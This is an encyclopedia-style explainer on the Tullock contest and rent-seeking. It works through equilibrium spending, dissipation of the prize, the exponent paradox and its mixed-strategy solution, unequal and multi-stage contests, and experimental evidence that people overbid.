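# The Tullock contest: how rivals spend to win a prize, and how much of it they waste

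## Tullock's lottery and the waste it predicts

The Tullock contest is a model in game theory of rivals who use up resources to win a prize that only one of them can have. Each contestant chooses how much effort to put in (money, time, research, arms), and nobody gets the effort back. In the basic version, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. The American economist Gordon Tullock set out the model in 1980 to work out how much of a prize's value rivals use up in competing for it. Economists have since applied it widely. *The theory of contests* (2007), Corchón's survey of the field, lists election advertising, lawsuits, wars, lobbying and bids to host the Olympic Games.

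### Rents and the cost of chasing them

The prize Tullock had in mind was a rent, which in this branch of economics means a gain from holding a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, rather than producing more. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, describe it as a benefit that a competitive market would not provide.

Suppose a good costs $2 to make, and competing firms sell 200 units of it at that price. The government then gives one firm the sole right to sell it. The firm raises the price to $3, sells 100 units, and makes a profit of $100, which economists call a rent.

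Before Tullock, economists counted only the loss from sales that no longer happen. They left out the $100 because the firm receives what the buyers pay. Some people would have paid between $2 and $3 for a unit that costs $2 to make, and they now go without. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, that loss comes to $50. Economists call it the deadweight loss, or the Harberger triangle, after Arnold Harberger, who in 1954 put it at about 0.1 per cent of national product for the United States. Studies of tariffs also found small numbers. Tullock, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), began with the puzzle of why the measured losses were tiny for practices that economists normally deplored.

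Tullock's answer was that firms will spend money to get a monopoly worth $100. Looking back on the argument in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) gives the case of a firm that can force out its competitors by investing $99, and so gain a monopoly profit of $100. The investment is worthwhile, but proper accounts would show a profit of only $1. A statistician who went by profits would conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered, even though $99 worth of resources had gone into securing it. Economists now call this kind of spending rent-seeking. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) states the principle that a transfer becomes a social cost when people use up real resources to capture it.

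Theft illustrates the same point without diagrams. Stealing $100 only transfers it, so the theft itself leaves society's total wealth unchanged. But the thief used time and tools, the victim had bought locks, and other thieves spent hours trying and got nothing. Hillman and Long stress that the thieves commit their time and tools before anyone knows which of them will succeed.

Three journals rejected the paper, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that its ideas were already well known. The *Western Economic Journal* published it, and by Tullock's account nobody responded.

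### The assumption that the whole rent goes

How much of the $100 do the rivals spend between them? The early answer was all of it.

Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), without citing Tullock. She studied import licences, using India and Turkey as examples. Where officials gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building capacity it didn't need. Where officials decided case by case, businessmen travelled to the capital or hired officials' relatives. In her formal model, workers leave farming for the licence trade until the average income there, including that of people who get no licence, falls to the farm wage. The rents therefore equal the farm wage multiplied by the number of people who seek licences without getting any. This is roughly the value of what those people could have produced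 elsewhere, though not exactly, because farm labour has diminishing returns.

Krueger estimated that rents in India were 7.3 per cent of national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences in Turkey were about 15 per cent of national product in 1968. These figures measure the size of the prizes. As Henderson points out in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, she did not try to estimate what share of the rents the competition used up. Treating her percentages as waste relies on the model's assumption that people keep joining the competition for rents until it pays no better than farming.

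Richard Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), a working paper published as an article the next year, states the assumptions explicitly. The first is that becoming a monopolist is itself a competitive business, so the expected profit from trying is zero. The second is that the cost of trying is constant, so the last dollar spent buys as much as the first. In his example, ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. The winner makes a large profit and the other nine lose their stakes, but together they spend $1 million, the full value of the monopoly. Posner thought this also explained why nobody had noticed the cost, because most of it lies in failed attempts, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns.

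Tullock challenged this answer in "Efficient Rent Seeking," which appeared in 1980 in *Toward a Theory of the Rent-Seeking Society*, a collection he edited with James Buchanan and Robert Tollison. He opened by complaining that most of the book's other chapters assumed that rivals spend the entire rent. He argued that this is not necessarily true, because the average cost and the marginal cost of effort can differ. A contestant decides when to stop by considering how much one more dollar would add to its chances. Whether it has a surplus depends on how much its dollars have added on average. If the early dollars added more than the last one did, the contestant stops with a surplus, and the rivals together spend less than the prize.

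### The lottery contest

To see how large the surplus is, one needs a rule that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. Tullock's basic rule works like a raffle. Every dollar of effort buys one ticket, the tickets go into a hat, and someone draws the winner. With two players who spend x and y, the first wins with probability x/(x+y). If neither spends anything, each has an even chance. (Tullock's general rule raises efforts to a power r before taking shares; the lottery is the case r = 1, and other values can change the answer a good deal.)

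Let the prize be worth V to both players. The model assumes that they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome: a half chance of $100 is worth exactly $50 to them. The first player's expected payoff is then

V·x/(x+y) − x

The first term is the value of the tickets and the second is their price, which the player pays whether it wins or loses.

Now hold the rival's effort y fixed and ask which x is best. One more dollar of effort adds V·y/(x+y)² to the first term (this is its derivative with respect to x) and adds 1 to the cost. The player should keep spending as long as the gain exceeds 1, and stop where the two are equal:

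V·y/(x+y)² = 1

Multiply out, take the square root, and the best response to y is

x = √(V·y) − y

as long as y is less than V. Against a rival who spends V or more, the best response is to stay out.

With V = 100, the formula gives a best response that rises with the rival's spending until the rival spends 25, then falls. The best response is 9 against a rival who spends 1, 16 against 4, and 25 against 25, but only 16 against 64 and 9 against 81.

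A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own choice. Here it is a pair of efforts that are best responses to each other. The first player's condition is V·y = (x+y)², and by the same reasoning the second player's is V·x = (x+y)². The right-hand sides are identical, so x = y. Substituting this into the second condition gives V·x = 4x², so x = V/4. Zero effort by both is not an equilibrium, because either player could then win the whole prize by spending a single cent.

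For a prize of 100, then, each player spends 25. Together they spend 50, so the contest uses up half the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, so each expects to gain 25 after paying 25. Neither can do better by changing only their own spending. A player who cuts back to 20 expects to gain about 24.4, and one who goes up to 30 expects to gain about 24.5.

These numbers illustrate Tullock's distinction between average and marginal returns. Against a rival who spends $25, a player's first dollar raises its chance of winning the $100 prize from 0 to 1 in 26, which is worth about $3.85. The twenty-fifth dollar adds only about $1.02, but the average return on all 25 is $2 per dollar. Because the average return exceeds the marginal return, each player expects to gain $25 after its spending, and the two together keep half the prize.

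Both players would be better off if they both spent less. If they agreed to spend 1 each, the odds would still be even and each would expect to net 49. But a player who broke the agreement and spent 9 would win nine times in ten and expect to net 81. Without some way to enforce the agreement, each ends up spending 25 again.

### More rivals

With n identical players the reasoning is the same, except that y now stands for the combined effort of the other n − 1. In equilibrium each player spends

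(n−1)V/n²

and the total is (n−1)V/n. Divide that total by the prize and the result is the dissipation rate, the share of the prize's value that the contestants spend in pursuing it: (n−1)/n. Each player expects to keep V/n². For a prize of 100:

| Players | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
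| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As the number of players n grows, each player spends less but the total rises. Each player buys fewer tickets because each ticket has a smaller chance of winning when more are in the draw. But a new ticket also reduces the chances of the tickets its buyer already holds. With two equal players, each holds half the tickets, so half of what a new ticket gains comes at the buyer's own expense, while with a hundred players almost all of it comes from others. Players with small shares therefore have less reason to hold back, and total spending rises to V(1 − 1/n).

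A lottery contest wastes nearly the whole prize only when there are very many rivals, and Hillman and Long add that nothing must keep newcomers out. The common belief that it always wastes the whole prize is further off when there are fewer rivals. Posner's ten firms would spend $90,000 each in a lottery contest, or $900,000 in all, which is a tenth less than his figure. For two firms competing for one licence, assuming that the whole prize is wasted gives twice the true figure.

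Free entry partly restores Krueger and Posner's conclusion. Corchón analyses a version in which people choose between joining the contest and doing productive work. They join until the expected gain, V/n², has fallen to what the work would pay. If the prize is 100 and the work pays 1, ten people join and spend 90 between them. They also give up 10 in productive income, which brings the total cost to 100, the full value of the prize. So contestants can spend less than the prize is worth while society still loses its full value, provided that entry is free and contestants give up other work to compete.

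### Spending and waste

The model adds up what contestants spend, and we have so far counted all of it as waste. How much is actually wasted depends on where the spending goes, which the model leaves out.

Bribes are the clearest exception. Suppose the two firms each give 25 to a minister, who favours each firm in proportion to its bribe. Their payoffs and the dissipation rate are the same as before, but the minister now has the 50, so society has so far lost nothing. Krueger and Posner both knew this argument and thought it incomplete, because bribes make the minister's job worth competing for. Krueger pointed to people who collect degrees to qualify for government posts, or stay unemployed while they wait for one. How much is wasted in this contest for the job has to be worked out separately.

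Posner used the same logic to find a way to save resources. Applicants for American television licences spent heavily on hearings before the regulator. An auction would turn that spending into a payment to the public, though he warned that bidders might spend money on rigging it.

Research is harder to classify. In an essay on how to define rent-seeking, Tullock (2005, *The Rent-Seeking Society*) imagines three companies racing for a patent worth $1 million. One spends $1 million and gets it. The other two spend $800,000 each and get nothing, though they solved many of the same problems in secret. The social loss looks severe, and Tullock admitted that the race resembles rent-seeking. But unlike lobbying for a monopoly, the race produces an invention. Whether $2.6 million was too much depends on what the invention is worth to the people who use it, which the contestants' payoffs don't include.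 Corchón concludes that a planner who cared about welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidise a research contest.

Counting only the contestants' effort can also understate the damage. Hillman and Long repeat Tullock's example of a government that wants to favour bus drivers. It cannot openly pay them for doing nothing, so it has them drive nearly empty buses on routes that make no economic sense. The drivers' time and the use of the buses are costs of disguising the gift, and neither is part of any contestant's effort. The deadweight loss from a monopoly price is also separate from that effort. In the $100 monopoly described earlier, two lobbying firms would add $50 of spending to a deadweight loss that was already $50. If the firms paid bribes instead, they would add nothing to the loss unless people began competing for the minister's job.

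## How returns to effort and unequal rivals change the waste

In the lottery contest, a player who spends twice as much as a rival wins two times in three. Other contests may reward a lead more or less than that. Tullock's general rule allows for this through the exponent r. With two players who spend x and y, the first wins with probability

x^r/(x^r + y^r)

The odds between them are therefore (x/y)^r. Twice the effort gives odds of 2 to 1 when r = 1, 4 to 1 when r = 2 and 8 to 1 when r = 3. When r = 0, effort makes no difference and each rival has an even chance of winning.

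### The exponent and the total bill

The method used for the lottery carries over. Raise each rival's effort to the power r, add the results up and call the sum S. The player's expected payoff is V·x^r/(x^r + S) − x, and one more dollar of effort pays for itself as long as

V·r·x^(r−1)·S/(x^r + S)²

is greater than 1. If all n players choose the same x, then S = (n−1)x^r and the expression reduces to V·r(n−1)/(n²x). Setting it equal to 1 gives

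x = r(n−1)V/n²

The total is r(n−1)V/n, which is the lottery's total multiplied by r. For two players and a prize of 100:

| r | Chance of winning with twice the rival's effort | Effort of each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 37.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 89% | 75? | 150? |

The last row has question marks because the formula does not describe an equilibrium there. Each player wins with probability 1/n, so each expects to gain V/n minus its effort, or V(n − r(n−1))/n². That is negative once r exceeds n/(n−1), and a player who expects to lose money can spend nothing instead. The limit on r is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. At the limit, the rivals together spend the full value of the prize.

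### When the formula exceeds the prize

When r = 3 and two players compete for a prize of 100, the calculus solution is for each to spend 75. Each has an even chance of winning, worth 50, so each expects to lose 25. A player who moves to 74 or 76 expects to lose slightly more than 25, but one who drops to zero loses nothing. Spending 75 is therefore only a local optimum, and both players spending 75 is not an equilibrium. As in the lottery, both spending zero is not an equilibrium either.

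In "Efficient Rent Seeking," Tullock tabulated the formula for various exponents and numbers of players and divided the tables into zones. In some zones total effort exceeded the prize, which economists call overdissipation, and Tullock took these results seriously. *Rents, dissipation and lost treasures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi, 2005) reconstructs his reasoning. Contestants might start with modest sums and then raise them step by step, because they cannot recover what they have already spent and the next increment still looks worthwhile. If they all foresaw the losses and stayed out, a single entrant could win the prize by spending very little, so somebody would enter. Tullock concluded that a contest may still attract entrants even when it has expected losses.

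Tullock defended this paradox for years, writing in *The reluctant gamesperson* (1995), "I invented one and I am now defending it." He granted in the same comment that an exponent above 2 is probably unusual in practice. But 2 is the limit only for two rivals. With ten, the formula already fails at r = 1.2.

### Randomising

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, solved the two-player game by letting players use mixed strategies, in which each player draws its effort at random according to fixed probabilities. If efforts come in whole cents up to some maximum, each player has a finite list of choices, and John Nash had proved that every such game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Continuous efforts raise a difficulty because each player's payoff jumps at zero. If neither player spends anything, each has an even chance of winning,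 but if one spends even a cent, it wins for certain. One player's gain at the jump equals the other's loss, so their combined payoff does not jump, and an equilibrium still exists.

Overdissipation cannot occur on average in any such equilibrium. Each player can avoid a loss by spending nothing, so neither has a negative expected payoff. The two expected payoffs add up to the prize minus expected total effort, so expected total effort cannot exceed the prize.

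With continuous efforts and r above 2, the players' expected total spending equals the prize, V. To see why, suppose the lowest effort either player ever makes is some positive amount m. Raising it by 1 per cent costs m/100 and raises that player's chance of winning, p, by r·p(1−p) percentage points. At the best choice the cost equals the gain, so m equals V·r·p(1−p), averaged over what the rival might spend. The rival never spends less than m, so 1−p is at least a half, and m is at least r/2 times the player's expected winnings. With r above 2, the player would spend more than it expects to win and would do better spending nothing, so m cannot be positive.

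So the efforts in the mix must reach down towards zero, where the expected gain also approaches zero. Every effort in the mix must give the same expected gain, or the player would drop the worse ones. That gain is therefore zero, and the players together spend the full V on average.

The argument also requires that players not spend exactly zero with any regularity, because a rival could then win with a cent whenever they did. Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi's own solution has this problem, because players sometimes stay out. With r = 3 and a prize of 100, each player enters four times in five and spends 60 when entering, for an expected gain of zero. A player who always entered with a cent would win whenever the other stayed out, one time in five, and so expect to gain almost 20.

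As r grows without bound, the contest becomes what economists call an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays. With two players and a prize of 100, each picks an effort at random between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely. Against this rival, an effort of 30 wins 30 per cent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, which is what it cost. Any other amount up to 100 also breaks even. Each player spends 50 on average, so their total spending averages 100. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, found that average total spending equals the prize in such contests however many people compete.

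Even when total spending averages $100, it can be well above that in a single contest, for example if one player draws 80 and the other 60. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, 1999) calculates that in an all-pay auction with two players, total spending exceeds the prize half the time, and that the frequency falls to 44 per cent as the number of players grows. An observer who sees rivals spend $140 on a $100 prize therefore can't conclude that they miscalculated, but an average of $140 over a long run of contests would suggest that they did.

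### Tullock's objections

Tullock was never persuaded that players should randomise. In *Another part of the swamp* (1987), he imagines bidding $95 every time in an all-pay auction for $100 against nine people who randomise correctly. He would win 95 per cent of rounds, for a profit of $5 each, and lose $95 in each of the rest, so he would break even on average. Randomising would do no better, so he sees no reason to do it. The nine others would then lose heavily, so they would change their play too.

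The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium fails. An equilibrium requires only that nobody can gain by changing alone, and a bidder who switches to always bidding $95 gains nothing. Once the others notice the habit, one of them can outbid it with $96. The example is a better reason to doubt that real people behave this way, since it is hard to say why they would randomise in the right proportions if doing so earns no more than a fixed bid.

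In his 1995 comment, Tullock also objected that Baye and colleagues' example, which had a prize of $1, would give a different answer for Germans counting in marks. He is right when players can spend only in fixed steps. Suppose the prize is $2 and efforts must be whole dollars. Both spending nothing is an equilibrium, because a player who raises its effort to $1 wins the prize but nets only $1, the same as its half chance of $2 was worth. Both spending $1 is also an equilibrium. The players waste nothing in the first equilibrium and the whole prize in the second, and the theory does not determine which one occurs. Tullock wrongly blamed the exponent for this ambiguity, which comes from the fixed steps. The chances of winning depend only on the ratio of efforts, which is the same in any currency, and the ambiguity about total waste disappears when players can spend any amount.

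Tullock's question about who gets to play is harder to dismiss. Suppose ten people want a prize of 100 and r = 1.5. If all ten followed the formula, they would lose money on average. In one equilibrium, two of them spend 37.5 each and expect to gain 12.5 each, while the other eight stay out because any effort would lose them money on average. But all ten want to be one of the two. Tullock argued that there must therefore be an earlier contest over the places, and that the two contests together might use up the whole prize or more. The solution for two given players leaves out that earlier contest.

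It also leaves out escalation, since both players commit their efforts once, simultaneously. In 2001 Tullock and Alan Lockard collected the debate in a book subtitled *Chronicle of an Intellectual Quagmire*, and still described the paradox as unsolved. That was too pessimistic for the game as Tullock had written it, with two players and simultaneous efforts.

### Steeply rising costs

Rivals spend less in total when the exponent r is below 1. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, point out that even a very large number of rivals then spend no more than a fraction r of the prize's value. With r = 0.5, they spend about half of it.

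A low exponent can also represent rising costs. In the raffle, each ticket has the same chance of winning. If the price per ticket rises with the number bought, so that s tickets cost s² dollars, a player who spends x dollars gets √x tickets. Against a rival who spends y dollars, that player's chance of winning is √x/(√x + √y), which is Tullock's rule with r = 0.5. If s tickets cost s³ dollars, r is one third, and two rivals for a prize of 100 dollars spend less than 17 dollars in total.

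This works only if costs rise steeply as a player buys more tickets. If the price of every ticket doubles, players buy half as many and spend the same amount. Likewise, if a regulator doubled the fee for every page of a licence application, applicants would submit shorter applications but spend just as much.

Steep costs don't reduce waste in every kind of competition. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies people who take costly actions to show their ability, such as students who take hard exams. Under a standard assumption about costs, making the exam harder leaves the wasted share of the benefit unchanged. Candidates do less of the activity, but each unit costs more, and they must still spend enough to distinguish themselves from less able people. The same holds in the all-pay auction because only the ranking of efforts counts. Steep costs reduce waste in Tullock's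 contest because a small effort still has a fair chance of winning.

As in the lottery, new entrants can undo the saving. With r = 0.5 and a prize of 100 again, but a fee of 1 to take part, fifty people enter before the expected gain no longer covers the fee. They spend 49 on the contest itself and 50 on fees, or 99 in total. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in general, entry costs and effort together approach the full prize as the entry cost becomes small. Like a bribe, a fee paid to the organiser is not itself waste, but time or paperwork required to enter is.

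### Unequal rivals

So far the players have been identical. Now let the prize be worth 100 to one and 50 to the other, with r = 1. The rule for when to stop spending is the same as before, applied to each player's own valuation:

100·y = (x+y)² and 50·x = (x+y)²

The right-hand sides match, so x = 2y. Substituting gives 100y = 9y², so the weaker player spends 11.1 and the stronger 22.2. Together they spend 33.3, whereas two players who each valued the prize at 100 would spend a total of 50.

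Part of the drop comes from the weaker player, who values the prize at only 50 and so has less reason to fight for it. But the stronger player also spends less than the 25 it would spend against an equal. In the basic contest, a player's best response rises with the rival's effort until the two efforts are equal, then falls. The weaker player is outspent, so it responds to its rival's higher effort by cutting back. The stronger player outspends its rival, so it responds to the rival's lower effort by spending less too. In equilibrium, the stronger player spends 22.2 and the weaker player 11.1.

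The stronger player wins two times in three and expects to net 44.4, while the weaker expects to net 5.6. The stronger player would prefer a coin toss for the prize, which would give it an expected 50 with no effort. Corchón shows that this preference reverses once one side values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other. The stronger player then expects more from the contest than from the coin toss, even after subtracting its effort, so it has no reason to agree to draw lots instead.

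Unequal ability reduces spending much as unequal values do. Suppose both players value the prize at 100, but one gets nine tickets for every dollar and the other gets one. By Cornes and Hartley's formula, they spend 18 in all. Cornes and Hartley add that this saving disappears in large contests, because once there are enough of the most efficient contestants, they push the others out or account for most of the spending, and compete with each other as equals.

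### Contests fought in several battles

Rivals who start out equal can become unequal when a contest has several stages, as when a lawsuit goes through appeals or candidates for a party's nomination compete in one state after another. In a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, where every battle is a lottery, a score of one-all makes the last battle the basic contest, from which each player expects to net 25. In the second battle, the leader is therefore playing for 75, the difference between 100 and 25, while the laggard is playing for only 25. They behave like rivals with unequal prize values, so the leader spends 14.1 and the laggard 4.7.

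Economists call this the discouragement effect. Across all the battles, the two rivals together spend about 64 on average, compared with 50 in a single battle. That still leaves over a third of the prize.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, ask whether a long enough series would use up everything. They assume that returns to effort within each battle do not increase, which for Tullock's rule means an exponent of 1 or less. If the shortest possible route to victory takes L battles, and each battle is a lottery, total effort stays below

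(1 − (1/4)^L)·V

The quarter is the share of the stakes that each player keeps in an even lottery. For best-of-three, L is 2 and the ceiling is 94 per cent, far above the 64 per cent that the players actually spend. The formula is therefore a loose forecast of spending, and the ceiling rises towards 100 per cent as L grows.

The paper's other results show that the waste in a long contest depends heavily on whether early wins last. In a tug-of-war, where a player must get a set number of wins ahead, spending stays below a fixed share of the prize however large the required lead, because an early advantage builds up until the laggard effectively gives in. If victory instead requires a set number of wins in a row, one loss wipes out the whole lead, so the laggard always has something to fight for, and spending approaches the full prize as the required run gets longer.

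### The choice of formula

All these results come from one formula, which Tullock chose largely for convenience. He explained in 1995 that he wanted economies of scale and that an exponent was the standard textbook way to get them. In 1996, Stergios Skaperdas gave a stronger justification by deriving the formula from a list of conditions, which Corchón's survey sets out.

- Anyone who makes an effort has some chance of winning.
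- More effort raises one's own chance and lowers the others'.
- Only efforts count, and not who makes them.
- The effort of people who are not taking part has no influence.
- If a contestant drops out, the relative odds of those who remain stay the same.

A rule that meets these five conditions must convert each effort into a score and make each chance of winning a share of the total score. Add a sixth, that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nothing, and the score must be effort raised to a power. That is Tullock's rule. (Jack Hirshleifer's alternative, in which the difference between efforts matters, meets the first five conditions but not the sixth.)

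Corchón accepts the first four conditions as reasonable but disputes the fifth with the example of a sports league. Team 1 always gets the better of Team 2 in their two matches, and Team 2 always beats Team 3. Team 1 either wins both its matches against Team 3 or loses both, with equal probability. Those matches decide whether Team 1 or Team 2 wins the league, so each wins it half the time. If Team 3 is removed, Team 1 always wins, although the fifth condition would keep the odds between Teams 1 and 2 even. This problem does not arise with only two contestants, so the ratio form is easier to justify for two contestants than for many.

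Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, show that in a two-player Tullock contest with any exponent, extra effort by the player who is ahead lowers the return on the trailing player's next dollar. They call this suppression. In a lottery for $100 where the leader spends $30 and the trailing player $10, that next dollar is worth about $1.88. If the leader spends $40, it is worth $1.60. They also construct a different rule, a cubic polynomial cut off at 0 and 1, with a parameter that can turn suppression into its opposite, which they call empowerment.

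A patent race is one example. Where patents are strong, more research by the leading firm tightens its control of the field and makes the other firm's research less useful. Where knowledge leaks easily, the leader's discoveries make the follower's research more productive. The cubic is a convenient test case that reduces a whole legal and technical setting to one parameter, but it is enough to show that suppression is not a general feature of contests.

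Unequal rivals spend less under suppression because the weaker side cuts back and the stronger side then does the same. Under empowerment, both reactions reverse. The weaker side spends more when the stronger side does, and the stronger side has reason to spend more when the weaker side cuts back. Whether a gap between two firms reduces their spending may therefore depend on how easily each can learn from the other.

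## What people spend in the laboratory and in lobbying

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter sets the prize and the rule for winning it, and sees everything people spend. Outside the laboratory, both the prize and the spending are hard to observe, so it is easier to start checking Tullock's predictions with experiments.

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of Tullock's lottery (r = 1) in 1989. Subjects competed in pairs for $8, with new pairings each round. They spent $2.24 on average, 12 per cent more than the equilibrium prediction of $2. In a version with r = 3, subjects spent $3.34, which is 14 per cent less than the correct prediction of about $3.90, calculated by Baye and colleagues. Millner and Pratt's own comparison made subjects look much more restrained, because it used a prediction of $6 from the formula that stops working above r = 2. Neither result is a clean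 test, because subjects could add to their spending over a short interval, whereas Tullock's players commit once.

### How much people overspend

Later experiments found much more overspending in the lottery. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) pooled 30 studies and calculated an overbidding rate for each, defined as the gap between actual and equilibrium effort divided by equilibrium effort. The median rate was 72 per cent. Overspending was statistically significant in 28 of the studies, where it ranged from 10 to 256 per cent.

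An overbidding rate is not a measure of waste. Two players who each spend 72 per cent too much still spend only 86 on a prize of 100, because their equilibrium total is 50. Four players who do the same spend 129. In general, n players use up more than the whole prize once their overbidding rate passes 1/(n−1). An experiment by Lim and colleagues, which Sheremeta describes, shows how quickly this happens as groups grow. The last column follows from their overbidding rates:

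| Players | Equilibrium total, as share of prize | Overbidding rate | Actual total, as share of prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Nine people spent almost three times the value of the prize they were competing for. The average across the experiments in Sheremeta's survey is much lower. *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) reports it as about 16 per cent more than the prize, which is still more than any equilibrium of Tullock's game allows on average.

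### Mistakes and the pleasure of winning

A dislike of risk can't explain why subjects overspend, since it normally makes people spend less in a lottery contest. Mistakes could explain it, if there is more room for them above the equilibrium than below it. In a four-player contest for 120, the equilibrium effort is 22.5. Someone who picks at random between 0 and 60 spends 30 on average, which looks like overbidding, while someone who picks at random between 0 and 40 averages 20, which looks like underbidding. When Sheremeta ran both versions, subjects with 60 to spend averaged 29.3 and those with 40 averaged 21.0.

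Those averages are very close to what random guessing would produce, but they don't prove that anyone guessed, because subjects with 60 were also richer and may have felt freer to spend. Guessing would also explain why overbidding rises with the number of players, because the equilibrium effort falls as rivals join while the average random guess stays the same. It also fits the two studies in the survey that found no significant overbidding, since both kept subjects' budgets well below the value of the prize.

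Players also lose little by their own mistakes. With four players and a prize of 100, someone who doubles the equilibrium effort from 18.75 to 37.5, while the others keep theirs at 18.75, lowers their expected gain from 6.25 to 2.5. A loss of less than 4 is hard to notice when each round pays either 100 or nothing. But if all four double their effort, each loses 12.5 on average.

The other popular explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this by having subjects play 30 rounds for a prize of 120 and then one round for a prize of zero, after telling them that they would have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40 per cent still bid something in the last round, and those who bid more in it had also tended to bid more when the prize was 120 (correlation 0.31). Some may have bid because the experimenter seemed to expect it, and subjects who misunderstood the earlier rounds may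 have misunderstood the last one too.

These two explanations imply different amounts of waste. If the four players who spend 129 on a prize of 100 overspend by mistake, they lose 29 between them. If each would also pay 72 for the pleasure of winning, the prize is worth 172 to whoever gets it, and the players have used up three quarters of that value, as the theory predicts. The pleasure would have to be large, though, because an overbidding rate of 72 per cent requires it to be worth 72 per cent of the prize money.

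Comparing experiments has not settled the matter. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed Sheremeta's data and estimated that overbidding rises with subjects' budgets until the budget is about 1.4 times the prize, then falls. Overbidding was 45 percentage points higher in experiments that subjects played only once, which suggests that inexperience contributes to it. It was lower in countries with more ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity.

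The last result deserves little weight. The 39 observations come from five Western countries, so diversity takes only five values, and its apparent effect could be due to anything else that differs between those countries. Chowdhury and Marini could not give larger studies more weight because they lacked the sample sizes and standard errors. The finding about inexperience is more plausible, but all seven one-shot observations come from the United States, so the effect of inexperience is hard to separate from the effect of country.

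### Experiments that change one thing

An experiment that changes a single feature of the contest gives better evidence. At the University of East Anglia and Purdue University, 192 participants played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four for a prize of 160 pence. Half of the groups read the usual instructions, which give the chance of winning as a formula. The other half, with the same odds and payoffs, bought numbered tickets and saw the winning number after each round.

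The equilibrium was 30 pence each. Groups given the contest as a formula spent an average of 51.7 pence each, and groups given it as a raffle spent 40.7, so the raffle version halved the excess over equilibrium, from 72 to 36 per cent. Total spending was 102 per cent of the prize with the raffle, against 129 per cent with the formula. The gap between the versions appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen a draw, so part of the usual overspending seems to come from how people read the instructions. Spending also fell over the rounds in both versions, which supports inexperience as another cause. But 22 of the 24 groups in each version averaged more than the equilibrium, so a clearer description removes only part of the excess.

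Duffy and colleagues varied how players were removed from a repeated contest. In each round, four people competed for a prize of 100, which the experimenters divided in proportion to effort instead of awarding by lot. After each round there was a one-in-ten chance that a newcomer would replace one of the four. In some sessions the newcomer replaced whoever had earned least in that round, and in others the computer chose at random who would leave.

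A player who wants to earn as much as possible should spend 18.75 if the others do, but one who wants to earn more than the others should spend 25. If three players spend 18.75 and the fourth spends 25, the fourth earns 5.77, less than the 6.25 it would earn by matching them, but the others earn only 4.33 each. If the others each spend 40 instead, the player who spends 25 loses 7.8, while they lose 12.4 each. Whatever the others spend, a player who spends 25 never earns less than the average of the others.

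The threat of removal should therefore have raised spending, but average effort was lower when the worst performer left (25.43) than when the computer chose at random who left (27.50). The difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was from the fourth replacement period onwards, when the averages were 25.00 and 27.70. Without the threat, people were already spending more than survival would have required, and their choices varied much more than with it.

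Newcomers behaved much alike in both kinds of session. The threat worked mainly by removing people who spent erratically and keeping those who stayed near 25. This partly supports the idea that competition weeds out mistakes, but the survivors together still spent as much as the prize was worth, whereas players who maximised their earnings would have spent three quarters of that. The random-removal sessions also cast some doubt on the theory that people overspend for the pleasure of winning, since people overspent by nearly half in a contest that had no single winner.

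Losers in politics often care who beats them. A company may not mind losing a contract to a distant firm but dread losing it to its closest competitor. Most experiments leave this out. *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests* (Kovenock, Song and Trevisan, July 2026) compares three-player contests that include it with ordinary contests that have the same equilibrium. Two players had high stakes and one had low stakes. The high-stakes players overspent in the ordinary contests but stayed close to equilibrium when they cared who won. The low-stakes player overspent in both. Total spending in the new contests did not differ significantly from the equilibrium prediction, so overspending may be less general than the older experiments suggest.

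The theory is better at predicting the direction of changes in spending. A later review, *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), reports that total spending rises with the prize and does not fall as contestants join, and that weaker players spend less when they face stronger ones. An economist could therefore use Tullock's model to predict whether a policy will raise or lower spending, but with much less confidence in the amount.

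### The Tullock paradox

Spending on politics looks far too small by comparison. In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, when campaigns cost about $200 million and government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. Economists call this gap the Tullock paradox. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, updated the comparison with figures from the 2000 election. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties that year, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Crop producers and processors gave $3.3 million, and agriculture received $22.1 billion in loans and price supports.

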